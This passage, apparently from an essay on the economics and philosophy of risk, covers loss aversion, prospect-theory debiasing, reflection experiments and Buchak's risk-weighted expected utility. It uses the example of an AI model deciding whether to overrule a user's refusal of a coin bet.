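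Reck and Seibold apply the model to retirement in Germany, using administrative records of people born in 1946. Their Normal Retirement Age was 65, which official letters presented as the normal time to stop working. Roughly thirty times as many people retired in the month they reached 65 as would have if retirements were spread smoothly across ages, even though the pension rules gave them a financial reason to keep working. Reck and Seibold interpret this as loss aversion over leisure, in which people feel work beyond the normal age as a loss. They compare the spike with smaller ones at ages where only the financial incentives changed, and estimate that this feeling discourages each further period of work as much as losing 46% of the gross wage would.

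They then simulated two reforms that would each delay retirement by an average of 4.5 months. The table gives the change in total welfare, including the effect on public finances, in euros per worker over the rest of their life.

| Reform | Loss aversion is a bias (π = 0) | Loss aversion is a preference (π = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the Normal Retirement Age from 65 to 66 | +7,638 | +8,749 |
| Raise the pension bonus for working past the Normal Retirement Age from 6% to 10.4% a year | +8,219 | −523 |

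Raising the retirement age does well whether loss aversion is judged a bias or a preference. If it is a bias, people have been retiring too early to avoid a loss that does not matter, and the reform moves them closer to the age that is best for them. If it is a preference, they benefit because their leisure now compares better with what is normal. However, the gains go to the public finances. The reform also cuts pensions for people who retire before the new age, and the average worker is worse off by €2,379 if loss aversion is a bias and by €1,268 if it is a preference.

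The larger bonus pays people to work longer past a reference point that stays the same. They have €12,147 more to spend, but the burden of the extra work is equivalent to losing €2,187, and the pension system loses €1,741. That leaves a net gain of about €8,200. If their sense of loss counts, it subtracts another €8,743, and the reform does slightly more harm than good. The best bonus is 20.4% a year if loss aversion is a bias and 7.8% if it is a preference.

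The agreement about the retirement age depends on what people are loss averse about. Some may also have put off retirement to avoid falling short of a normal income, and a higher retirement age increases that shortfall for anyone who retires early. Reck and Seibold's preferred estimate is that these people make up 13% of the spike, although it relies on strong assumptions about when people would otherwise have retired. At that share, the reform's benefit is €7,630 if loss aversion is a bias and €2,713 if it is a preference. If the share were between about 18% and 40%, the reform would be beneficial if loss aversion is a bias but harmful if it is a preference. The journal version, Reck and Seibold (2026), still reports benefits from modest increases in the retirement age and ambiguous effects from financial incentives.

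There is no uncertainty in this model, and in slides on the paper Reck and Seibold (2025) list welfare under uncertainty as a question for further work. Still, the same idea is easy to apply to the coin bet. With λ = 2.25, the bet is worth −37.5 to the woman if her loss aversion counts and +25 if it does not, so in terms of π its value is

25 − 62.5π

The slides also relate π to Bernheim and Rangel's rule, under which one option is better only if it is better at both values of π. That assumes the person would choose without loss aversion in some frame. If the woman has such a frame, the rule does not rank the coin bet.

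For many other bets, the choice does not depend on π. If she stands to lose $100 on a fair coin, then under both values of π she should accept the bet when the prize is above $225 and refuse it when the prize is below $100. The assistant has to choose between the values only when the prize is between those amounts.

Evidence about how losses feel could help the AI judge whether a refusal is a mistake. Reck and Seibold cite a 2006 study by Kermer and colleagues, which found that people try to avoid losses because they wrongly expect them to be painful. They also cite later work suggesting that the pain is real and that people can reduce it by managing their emotions. If the woman refuses because she expects losing $100 to make her miserable, but she hardly minded losing that much before, she is wrong about the outcome and Bernheim's 2016 test could count her refusal as a mistake. The test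 could not count it as one if the earlier loss did make her miserable.

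## Correcting choices with a utility function measured by prospect theory

Prospect-theory debiasing is a method for correcting a person's choices using only those choices as evidence. An analyst uses a prospect-theory model to measure the person's basic utility, then recommends the option with the highest expected basic utility. If the method is sound, an assistant could overrule the woman's refusal of the coin bet without asking her why she refused.

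### How the correction works

Decision analysts usually measure a client's utilities by asking her to compare gambles with sure outcomes, but different kinds of question give different utilities. The method began as a way to solve this problem when Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed correcting the answers for loss aversion and probability weighting.

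They looked at two kinds of question. For a certainty equivalent, the analyst describes a gamble and the client names the sure amount that would be just as good. For a probability equivalent, the analyst names the sure amount and the client says how likely the prize would have to be for the gamble to be just as good. Suppose a client has linear basic utility, with the 1992 medians for λ and the probability weights. Asked for the sure amount that matches a 65% chance of $200, she says $100. Asked what chance of $200 matches a sure $100, she says 79%. If the utility of nothing is 0 and that of $200 is 1, her answers imply under expected utility theory that the utility of $100 is 0.65 and 0.79 respectively, while her basic utility for $100 is 0.5.

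Prospect theory explains both errors. In the first question she has nothing to lose, and she simply gives the 65% chance too little weight. In the second, the sure $100 becomes her reference point, so ending up with nothing feels like losing $100. The corrected formulas are

u(x) = w⁺(p) for a certainty equivalent

u(x) = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)) for a probability equivalent

where x is the sure amount and p is the chance of the prize. Both now give 0.5. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, corrections of this kind removed the discrepancy between the two methods.

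They took the sizes of the biases from published estimates, which is risky for an individual client. A client with the same probability weights but no loss aversion would answer the second question with about 53%. An analyst who still assumed that λ was 2.25 would calculate her utility for $100 as 0.31 and advise her to give up a sure $100 for a 32% chance of $200. About half of the Americans in Chapman and colleagues' surveys were loss tolerant, so an assistant that used the standard value of λ would often make this kind of mistake.

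The general procedure Thoma describes avoids this by fitting the model to the person's own choices. The analyst estimates her basic utility, λ and probability weights, discards λ and the weights, and calculates expected utility from her basic utility and the true probabilities. For the woman with the coin, who has linear basic utility, the bet is worth its average gain of $25, so the assistant accepts the bet she refused. If her basic utility had the median exponent of 0.88, the bet's expected utility would be about +12, and the assistant would still accept. With equal exponents for gains and losses, it would accept any bet on a fair coin in which she could win more than she could lose.

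Thoma points out that this correction removes loss aversion and probability weighting but not other effects of the reference point. With an exponent of 0.88, a sure gain of $500 has a basic utility of 237 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 has an expected basic utility of 218, so the assistant would recommend the sure gain. For losses of the same size the signs are reversed, so it would recommend the gamble over the sure loss. Bini and colleagues counted this pattern as irrational in their question about two scenarios with identical final amounts. An analyst can prevent it by defining basic utility over final amounts of money instead of gains and losses.

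Bleichrodt and colleagues recommended the corrected utilities only when an analyst cannot remove the biases in an interactive session with the client. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, notes that they were dealing with inconsistent survey answers, whereas later economists have used the method to correct people's private choices. He thinks talk of "true preferences" here has no empirical basis, and suggests reading the method as a way to make someone's preferences regular enough to use. An assistant can usually talk to the woman, so by the original proposal it should do that first, and use the corrected utilities only when it has to act and cannot reach her.

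### The case for means paternalism

Paternalism is interference in a person's affairs for her own good and without her consent. If the woman had asked the assistant to ignore her loss aversion, accepting the bet would not be paternalistic. Thoma lists four common reasons for opposing paternalism. Some people think a person's well-being consists in getting what she prefers. Others argue that she usually knows better than an official what is good for her, or that the state should be neutral between ideas of a good life. Overruling someone for her own good may also be insulting or intrusive, even if she benefits.

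All four objections are weaker against means paternalism, because it leaves a person's ends alone. If someone prefers a medicine because she wrongly believes it will cure her, giving it to her does not make her better off, and a doctor may well know its effects better than she does. The doctor can recommend a different one without questioning her wish to be cured.

Debiasing appears to suit a means paternalist better than most attempts to correct inconsistent choices. Joe's inconsistent choices between cake and fruit don't show which he prefers. A prospect-theory model, by contrast, provides a utility function even for someone who violates expected utility theory. If that function represents her ends, and expected utility theory gives the rational way to pursue them, the assistant has what it needs to improve on her choice.

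Thoma argues that a means paternalist must reliably know the person's ends and have good grounds for thinking that intervening would serve them better than the person would. Thoma illustrates why knowing the ends is not enough with a traveller who can reach her destination equally well by two roads. Forcing the traveller to take the right-hand road respects where she wants to go but does her no good.

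Li, Li and Wakker (2014) had defended going further against a client's wishes. *If nudge cannot be applied* used four thought experiments to argue that an analyst cannot always avoid the question of whether to go against a client's stated preference, and that respecting it is not always possible. They expected the argument to remain controversial. It has some force for an assistant that must answer the friend's offer while the woman is asleep, because declining is also a decision. But the assistant has a good record of what she would do, and she would have declined.

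### What basic utility may leave out

Thoma doubts that basic utility captures everything a person wants. It is a function of outcomes, which analysts usually describe as sums of money. The woman may also care about features of the bet itself, such as how widely the results are spread or how likely she is to lose anything. If she wants a low chance of loss for its own sake, refusing the bet serves an end that a calculation based on money alone leaves out. Her ends might still be inconsistent with one another, but resolving that inconsistency for her would be paternalism about ends, which the method was supposed to avoid.

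One response is to include these features in the description of the outcomes. Losing $100 after accepting a risky bet would then be a different outcome from losing $100 in some other way, and the two could have different utilities. Thoma accepts that this is possible in principle. In practice, the analyst would have to know which features matter to the woman, and may not be able to work that out from her choices. As with Ana and Bea, the same model can fit someone who cares only about money and someone who also cares about her chance of avoiding any loss.

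Discarding λ raises the same difficulty, as Bleichrodt and colleagues recognized. In a passage that Thoma quotes, they distinguish loss aversion that depends on irrelevant changes in how someone describes a decision from loss aversion with "intrinsic reasons" behind it. They propose to correct only the first kind. If a client has intrinsic reasons to mind a loss from her present position more than she values an equal gain, they count the extra weight as part of her genuine utility.

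An assistant could try to apply this distinction by describing the coin bet to the woman again in terms of her total wealth. If she now accepts, her loss aversion depended on the frame, and the 2001 proposal supports correcting it. If she still refuses because losing part of what she has matters more to her than gaining the same amount, λ belongs in her utility function, and even under the 2001 debiasing proposal the assistant should decline the bet.

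Thoma replies that the two kinds of loss aversion will be hard to separate in practice. She also questions whether dependence on a frame proves that someone has made an error. A means paternalist should not restrict what people may care about, she argues, and assuming that nobody's real ends can depend on a frame does so. She seems right about this, but a person who changes her answer might readily agree that the first description misled her. The assistant can ask her, and her reply would be better evidence of whether she made an error than the change alone.

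Some people may have no loss aversion for the assistant to remove. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, gave undergraduates and MBA students choices with real payments and losses. Most chose as if they considered only the net payment they would receive, though they might feel differently about losing their own savings. Harrison and Ross (2017), in *The empirical adequacy of cumulative prospect theory and its implications*, reviewed earlier research, reported new experiments and concluded that no single theory describes everyone's risky choices. Expected utility theory fits some people, and for the rest Harrison and Ross favour a theory that has probability weighting but no loss-aversion parameter (λ). An assistant would therefore have to check that prospect theory describes the user's choices before relying on a utility function measured with it.

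### The Cookie Monster

Suppose the woman cares only about money and the assistant has described the outcomes correctly. Her basic utility function must still measure how much more she values one amount than another. Thoma uses the Cookie Monster to explain why it may not. He values each cookie equally, however many he has eaten. Given a choice between 47 cookies for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100, he takes the 47, even though the gamble averages 50. He would be indifferent between the gamble and 45 cookies for certain.

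The Cookie Monster's caution is pure risk aversion: he simply does not want to risk having fewer cookies. He can nevertheless satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. One function that fits his choices is

u(x) = x^0.868

which gives about 28.3 for 47 cookies and 27.2 for the gamble. The function has diminishing utility even though his desire for cookies does not diminish. Anyone who read it as a measure of how much he values cookies would wrongly conclude that he cares less about the hundredth than the first.

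Basic utility in a prospect-theory model could mislead an analyst in the same way, unless λ and the probability weights absorb all of a person's pure risk aversion. Thoma cites some evidence that they do, from a 2007 experiment in which Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker compared utilities from a prospect-theory model with people's direct judgements of how strongly they preferred one amount of money to another. The two measures agreed, but every gamble had two outcomes, both gains, so the experiment could not show whether discarding λ leaves an accurate measure of value.

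Thoma has another objection, which applies even if basic utility measures value perfectly. She imagines that the Cookie Monster has a cousin, Cookie Aficionado, who also values every cookie equally but is indifferent between the gamble and 50 cookies for certain. She would therefore choose the gamble over a certain 47. The cousins have the same ends but pursue them differently, and Thoma thinks neither is irrational. If an assistant chose the gamble for the Cookie Monster, it would respect how much he values cookies but replace his attitude to risk with his cousin's. He would get three more cookies on average, but would have a 50% chance of getting none.

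Debiasing does this to everyone because it always maximises the average of basic utility, which expected utility theory does not require. An analyst could instead apply a concave function, one that flattens as utility rises, to the woman's basic utility and maximise the average of the result. The woman's choices would then satisfy the theory's axioms and remain cautious. Thoma grants for the sake of argument that violating expected utility theory is a mistake, although Lara Buchak and others deny it. Thoma argues that someone who stopped violating the theory might still refuse the coin bet.

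A defender of debiasing could insist that the Cookie Monster is making a mistake, since the gamble has the higher average value by his own measure. Some philosophers hold that utility in expected utility theory must measure how much a person values outcomes. Thoma notes that, on that view, the Cookie Monster would satisfy all the axioms and still not be an expected utility maximiser, and she considers this an unhelpful way to use the theory. However utility is defined, the axioms permit his choice, so anyone who wants to correct it needs an additional reason why a person ought to maximise average value.

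The defender could argue instead that λ and the probability weights measure error. Thoma doubts that all of their effect is a mistake, because that would mean everyone was trying to be risk neutral about value and failing. She thinks this very unlikely, given how much people's attitudes to risk vary. But some of the effect probably is a mistake. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) discusses the experiment in which Ryan Oprea found the same patterns in complex tasks without any risk. Oprea took these patterns as evidence against probability weighting and loss aversion. Wakker argues that they support both, with complexity as part of the explanation, and that they show how irrational risky choices can be.

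An attitude to risk cannot explain loss aversion in riskless choices, so finding it there is evidence for correcting some choices. But this evidence does not show how much of a particular person's loss aversion (λ) an assistant should remove. Perhaps the assistant could offer the person riskless versions of their bets and attribute to error only as much loss aversion as they show in those. Debiasing removes all loss aversion without making this comparison.

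### The closest-fitting expected utility model

Thoma thinks that if the assistant is going to make the woman's choices satisfy expected utility theory, it should change as few of them as possible by using the closest-fitting expected utility model, the one that departs least from her actual choices. Thoma credits the idea to Harrison and Ng (2016). Their paper, *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, values an insurance policy by finding the sure amount that would be as good for the customer as the policy and comparing it with the premium. If a person values money linearly but is very risk averse, debiasing gives her a linear utility function, while the closest-fitting model gives her a concave one and so keeps much of her caution.

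The woman's choices may not need correction at first. Suppose she has $10,000, a λ of 2.25, linear basic utility and no probability weighting. An expected utility function over her total wealth can reproduce all her choices if it falls by 2.25 for each dollar below $10,000 and rises by 1 for each dollar above. The closest-fitting model then matches her present preferences exactly, and the assistant declines the coin bet. Loss aversion conflicts with expected utility theory only when her reference point moves. If she receives $500 and gets used to having $10,500, she will refuse the same bet again. But under the function, accepting now has the higher expected utility, because she would end up with $10,400 or $10,650, both above the old reference point, where each dollar adds the same utility.

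An analyst who expects the reference point to move would usually choose a smooth function, because there is no reason to treat $10,000 differently from other sums. Under logarithmic utility, anyone who owns more than $300 should take the coin bet, so the analyst would overrule a woman with $10,000, just as debiasing would. The two methods differ when she could lose more. Under logarithmic utility, she should be indifferent to a coin bet that wins her $5,000 or loses her about $3,333, and she should refuse if both amounts are larger in the same proportion.

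A more concave utility function can preserve her refusal of the small bet. One example is the power function W^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where W is her wealth and a larger ρ means more risk aversion. Logarithmic utility is the case ρ = 1. If her wealth is $10,000, ρ must be about 33 for her to turn down the coin bet. The table compares her own choices on fair-coin bets with three possible corrections.

| Bet | Her own choice | Debiasing | Logarithmic utility | Power utility, ρ = 33 |
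|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win $150 or lose $100 | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Win $7,500 or lose $5,000 | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Win $10,000 or lose $1,000 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

Debiasing changes two of her three choices, while each of the concave functions changes only one. In the second bet, a debiasing assistant would risk half of her money for an average gain of $1,250, though the bet is worth −1,875 when calculated with her own λ. This supports Thoma's claim that debiasing departs further from a person's choices than expected utility theory requires.

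The comparison also shows that "closest" needs a definition. The two concave functions change the same number of choices, but the changes differ greatly in importance. Accepting the first bet leaves the woman 37.5 worse off by her own preferences, and refusing the third leaves her 3,875 worse off. With ρ = 33 she would also refuse to risk $215 on a coin toss, however large the prize, which is an instance of a general problem that the economist Matthew Rabin proved for expected utility theory. An analyst who weighs each change by its size would therefore choose logarithmic utility over the more concave function, and the assistant would accept the coin bet after all.

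The less intrusive method can thus give the same answer as debiasing for a small bet. When debiasing, the assistant accepts the bet because it treats the woman's loss aversion as an error, whereas with logarithmic utility it accepts because no smooth function of this kind can keep both her caution about $100 and her willingness to risk $1,000 for a large prize. But the woman may not care whether one formula can describe all her choices. Thoma allows an override only when the assistant is confident that it can serve the woman's ends better than she does, and the fit of a model cannot justify that confidence. Thoma also observes that only the woman can say which way of satisfying the theory she would prefer, and that once someone has asked her, there is arguably no need to overrule her.

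## What people endorse after reflection

Leonard Savage, a statistician who built his own version of expected utility theory, made the Allais choices when Maurice Allais presented them to him in 1952. He reconsidered, changed his answer to the second problem, and wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error, though he still felt drawn to his original answers. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. If most people react as Savage did, an assistant has some reason to treat such choices as mistakes by people's own standards. If people keep their choices after hearing an explanation and thinking again, that is evidence that they value what they were choosing. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested how people react, with conflicting results.

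### Reading the arguments

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes an early test that Kenneth MacCrimmon published in 1968. Business executives made choices and read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory. They then discussed the principles with MacCrimmon for about half an hour and could revise their answers. Most of their choices satisfied the principles either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that an experimenter who talks to someone for that long may unintentionally push them towards one answer.

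In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. Twenty-nine subjects answered a hypothetical version of the Allais problems. Those who had violated the independence axiom then read Savage's argument for it, those who had satisfied it read Allais's argument against it, and all of them chose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, subjects read both arguments before choosing. They rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing, yet most of them satisfied the axiom in the Allais problem. What people say about an argument can therefore be a poor guide to what they will choose.

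Hypothetical choices by 29 people are weak evidence. Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the first design with 147 subjects and real payments. The share who violated the axiom was about 41% both before and after they read an argument. But the violations were at first split fairly evenly between the Allais choices (A and D in the earlier table) and the opposite pair (B and C), while afterwards 50 people made the Allais choices and only 11 made the opposite pair.

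Of the people who began with the Allais choices, 17 kept them after reading Savage's argument and 16 switched to satisfy the axiom. Most of those who began with the opposite pair, B and C, gave it up. Allais had defended his pattern by appealing to the special value of certainty, and nobody has a comparable defence of the opposite pair. This suggests that reflection can separate mistakes from attitudes that people are prepared to defend. But 31 of the 87 people who had satisfied the axiom switched to the Allais choices after reading a few lines arguing for them. A larger share, 32 of 60, switched after reading Savage's argument, so people were not simply obeying whatever they read. Still, many of them seem to have had no settled view for the arguments to reveal.

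### Choosing a rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, whether they wanted certain rules to choose for them. Six of the rules were axioms that expected utility theory satisfies. Under transitivity, for example, a subject who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A when the options were A and C. Subjects who declined a rule made the choice it covered themselves. Accepting a rule could affect what a subject was paid.

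About 85% accepted each axiom. To check that people were not just agreeing to every rule they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck included six rules that reversed the axioms, such as one under which a person would choose C over A in the same example. Only about 10% accepted those.

The subjects then chose among gambles with prizes between $0 and $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected gambles in which people often violate the axioms. Of the subjects who had accepted the independence axiom, 75% violated it at least once. In general, people who had accepted an axiom violated it about as often as people who had declined it. In the last stage, each subject saw her conflicting choices beside the axiom she had accepted. She could change her choices, drop the axiom, do both, or change nothing.

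Across all six axioms, people changed their gambles to fit the axiom in 47% of the 468 conflicts, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices in the 47% as mistakes by the subjects' own standards. The rates vary widely between axioms, as this selection shows. The last two rows come from a shorter online experiment with 500 people.

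| Rule the person had accepted | Conflicts | Changed the gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Never take a gamble with worse chances throughout | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence (online) | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reverse of independence (online) | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

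People readily corrected themselves when they had answered the same question in two ways. They corrected themselves much less often for independence, the axiom at issue in the Allais choices. The third row makes it doubtful that many of them had rejected independence on reflection. People also left almost half of the conflicts in that row in place, though hardly anyone has a considered reason to prefer a gamble that gives worse chances at every level of prize. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest effort and fatigue as causes. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, people had more conflicts to go through, and the share they left in place rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last. An unchanged answer may just mean that someone was tired or did not follow the explanation.

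The last two rows of the table cast doubt on the revisions as well. Online, people who had accepted the reverse of independence changed their gambles to fit it as often as others changed theirs to fit independence. Nobody has argued for the reverse rule, so some of these people were probably confused or doing what they thought was expected. In the laboratory the rates were 34% and 24%, but that difference was not statistically reliable either.

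Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave the online subjects a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have obvious but wrong answers. Subjects who scored below average changed their gambles to fit the independence axiom in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. For those who scored above average, the figures were about equal, at 27% and 30%. If clearer thinking led people to revise towards the axiom, one would expect the higher scorers to have done so more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the correlation is hard to interpret, and people with low scores may also have more errors to correct.

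### Showing one decision in two ways

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, without ever stating an axiom to them. Outcomes were given as yearly spending after age 65. A student could choose a safe portfolio at 35, or a risky one that might do well or badly and would need another decision at 50. The experiment presented these options in seven formats. One showed two stages in sequence, each like a coin toss, and another showed only the final incomes and their overall chances. Expected utility theory requires the same choice in both.

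Students who had chosen differently in two formats saw both answers together and were asked whether the situations were different enough for different choices to make sense. They could then change one answer, both or neither. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the procedure. In this group, the share of possible pairs that were inconsistent fell from 22.4% to 8.4%, and from 26.1% to 8.9% for the two formats just described.

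Students were also shown pairs of answers that were already consistent. They changed only 1.9% of those, compared with 46% of the inconsistent pairs, so being asked was not enough to make them change. In about 46% of revisions, they said they had initially made a mistake, and in another 38% they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Only about 1% of explanations for revising mentioned what the experimenters wanted. People may not notice or admit that they are trying to please experimenters, and Benjamin and colleagues give little weight to these reports.

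They also name two faults in their design. The screen told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, and the word "but" hints that they had made an error. Equivalent options also had the same letter labels in different formats, which may have suggested that the answers should match.

One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students made a different choice at 50 depending on whether they had earlier turned down the safe portfolio, even though it was no longer available. The rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. These students might have used the forgone safe income as a reference point, but the model that Benjamin and colleagues tried predicted that this would make people bolder, and about as many became more cautious as became bolder. The result suggests that some people think past options should matter to them, but it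 doesn't show how.

Benjamin and colleagues fitted an expected utility model to the students' choices and estimated that the variance of random error fell by about 70% after reflection, while average risk aversion did not change systematically. The estimated utility function lay between a square root and a logarithm, so the students still cared about risk as well as average income. They were fairly tolerant of risk to begin with, and the estimates depend on the assumption that everyone's considered preferences fit the model. Even so, the result gives an assistant no reason to expect that reflection will make a person neutral towards risk.

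### Why the experiments disagree

*Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* and its replication gave people arguments both for and against obeying the independence axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people the axiom without any reason to break it. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that this made a difference, because a simple general rule is attractive when people don't see the reasons against it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects saw the axiom as a pattern of coloured circles, and a person who likes it in that form may not have thought about giving up a guaranteed $25,000. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) makes the same distinction between the two approaches, and describes both as involving a kind of education or "preaching".

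To avoid preaching, the retirement experiment split independence into small steps, each easy to accept when the two formats were shown side by side. Together with some standard assumptions, the steps imply expected utility theory. But the subjects never faced the Allais choices, and someone can accept every step and still resist the conclusion. She would then have to decide which to give up, as Savage did. The experiment also used only chances of 25% and 50%, so it did not test whether people would stand by the extra weight they give to very small chances.

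People's choices can become more consistent even when nobody mentions an axiom. Benjamin and colleagues report that Breig and Feldman gave people the same 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some of their answers. A measure of consistency with expected utility theory, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.676 to 0.761. Deference to an axiom cannot explain that rise. Together, the experiments support the modest view that reconsidering removes many careless inconsistencies, while a substantial minority still defend the Allais choices.

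These findings don't settle the case of the woman who refuses the coin bet. Neither Nielsen and Rehbeck nor Benjamin and colleagues studied choices involving losses, though Benjamin and colleagues recommend using their method to study loss aversion. Her single refusal also breaks no axiom, so the AI has no inconsistency to show her until it conflicts with another of her choices or with something she says she wants.

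### Gambles that are hard to value

Some economists doubt that the patterns express any attitude to risk that reflection could confirm. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared ordinary lotteries with "mirrors", which are riskless payments laid out to look like lotteries. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives the example of a 10% chance of $25, whose mirror pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain. In one version, subjects saw 100 boxes containing various sums. The lottery paid the contents of one box drawn at random, while the mirror paid a fixed amount determined by all the boxes together. The study had 673 subjects, according to Klement's investment newsletter (*Casting doubt on risk preferences*).

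A mirror has a correct value, but an ordinary gamble may not. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment valued a 1% chance of $400 at $12, and she might enjoy long shots. The mirror of that gamble pays $4 for certain, so anyone who values it at $12 has made a mistake. Oprea found that people did misvalue mirrors, and that their errors followed the same pattern as their valuations of lotteries. They behaved as if they were weighting probabilities when there were none, and as if they were loss averse when they could not lose. The people who did this most with mirrors also tended to do it most with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

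In a comment on the paper, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and attributed the match between mirrors and lotteries to a confusing design, since someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will treat the two alike. Three quarters of the subjects had made at least one error on questions testing their understanding of the instructions, and the match came from these subjects. They also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies.

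Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the finding disappears only if one both drops the subjects who made errors and uses the median. Among the quarter who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still shows the patterns. He argues that the median summarises these data poorly. Both sides may be describing the careful subjects correctly, since an average can show a pattern that the median subject does not. If so, some people who understand the instructions still misvalue mirrors, though many do not.

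In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber use the term for a person's doubt about which decision is best by her own preferences. In their experiments on risk, people put a value on a gamble and then reported how certain they were that they had valued it correctly. The less certain they were, the less their valuations changed with the probabilities. Someone unsure what a 5% chance and a 95% chance are worth tends to pull both values towards the middle, overvaluing the first and undervaluing the second, which is the pattern in the usual probability-weighting curve. The effect grew when Enke and Graeber made the problems more complicated.

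If a person says she is unsure, an assistant has reason not to treat her first valuation as a considered preference. But it can't infer the right valuation from her doubt, and people can also be certain and wrong. The assistant could sensibly apply Oprea's idea by showing her the arithmetic first. If she sees that the mirror of her long shot is worth $4 and still wants to pay $12 for the gamble, miscalculation no longer explains her choice, and she may just like the chance of winning.

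### Explaining a conflict and asking

Suppose the woman refuses the coin bet when the assistant describes it as a possible gain or loss, but accepts it when the assistant describes it in terms of her total wealth. The assistant could show her both answers, explain that the amounts and chances are the same, and ask whether she wants to change either answer. It should also give her the best reason to accept, which is a higher average payoff, and the best reason to refuse, which is safety.

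The assistant can't assume that describing the choice in terms of total wealth reveals her real preference. Benjamin and colleagues looked for a format in which people's first answers would predict what they chose after reconsidering, and found none. People didn't even move towards the answers they had given in the formats that seemed simpler. She might decide to refuse in both cases, which would show the assistant that accepting was her mistake.

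Ana would probably reply that she stands by her refusals, while Bea might be surprised at how often she has refused and ask the assistant to take such bets in future.

Bea might also agree because the assistant sounded as if it knew better. People who rely on an assistant for advice could defer to it more than to an experimenter, and it would often have a view about the answer. The assistant can use precautions from the experiments, such as asking about a few choices that are already consistent to see whether she changes those too. It should also ask again later, because a revision that Bea repeats without being reminded of the argument is better evidence of what she values than one she makes right after hearing it. In the retirement experiment, the median number of inconsistencies fell from 6 to 2 in the first session, but some had returned when the students came back weeks later.

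The woman's refusal would not be an error merely because she had no answer to the point about averages and could say only that she doesn't want to risk $100. People rarely have an argument for preferring chocolate to bananas, and many of the subjects who kept the Allais choices might have struggled to defend them to Savage. If she understands the amounts and the chances, the refusal doesn't defeat any other aim of hers, and she gives the same answer a month later, the assistant has good evidence that the refusal reflects something she values.

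## Whether risk aversion beyond diminishing utility can be rational

Suppose the woman reconsiders the coin bet and still refuses it. She has $10,000 and values every dollar equally, but she prefers safety to a higher average payoff. Expected utility theory can describe this caution only by giving her a curved utility function, and a function curved enough to explain refusing a small bet has absurd consequences for large ones. Buchak gives an example from Rabin's theorem in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. If someone with diminishing utility refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth, she must also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss, however large the prize.

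Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, separates a person's attitude to risk from how much they value money. Buchak argues that the woman's kind of caution can be fully rational. If Buchak is right, an assistant that accepts the bet for the woman is not correcting a mistake.

### Weighting each improvement

Arrange the possible outcomes of a gamble from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ. Let q₂ be the probability of getting at least the second-worst outcome, q₃ the probability of getting at least the third-worst, and so on. Expected utility is then the utility of the worst outcome plus each improvement on it, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much:

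EU = u₁ + q₂(u₂ − u₁) + q₃(u₃ − u₂) + … + qₙ(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Buchak applies a risk function r to each of those chances:

REU = u₁ + r(q₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(q₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(qₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the two formulas agree. If r(p) = p², a 1/2 chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 1/4. For example, a gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4 pays $2 on average. With linear utility and r(p) = p², it is worth 1 + (1/4)(1) + (1/16)(2) = $1.375.

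With the same r, the coin bet is worth −100 + (1/4)(250) = −37.5, so the woman refuses. This happens to be the bet's value under λ = 2.25, although r doesn't distinguish losses from gains. Rabin's problem doesn't arise either. Someone with linear utility and r(1/2) = 0.45 refuses to risk $100 for $110 but will risk $1,000 for any prize above about $1,222.

Buchak's theory also permits the Allais choices. In the table, winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $1 million has a utility of 1, and winning $5 million has a utility of 2.

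| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing | 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901 |
| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 |

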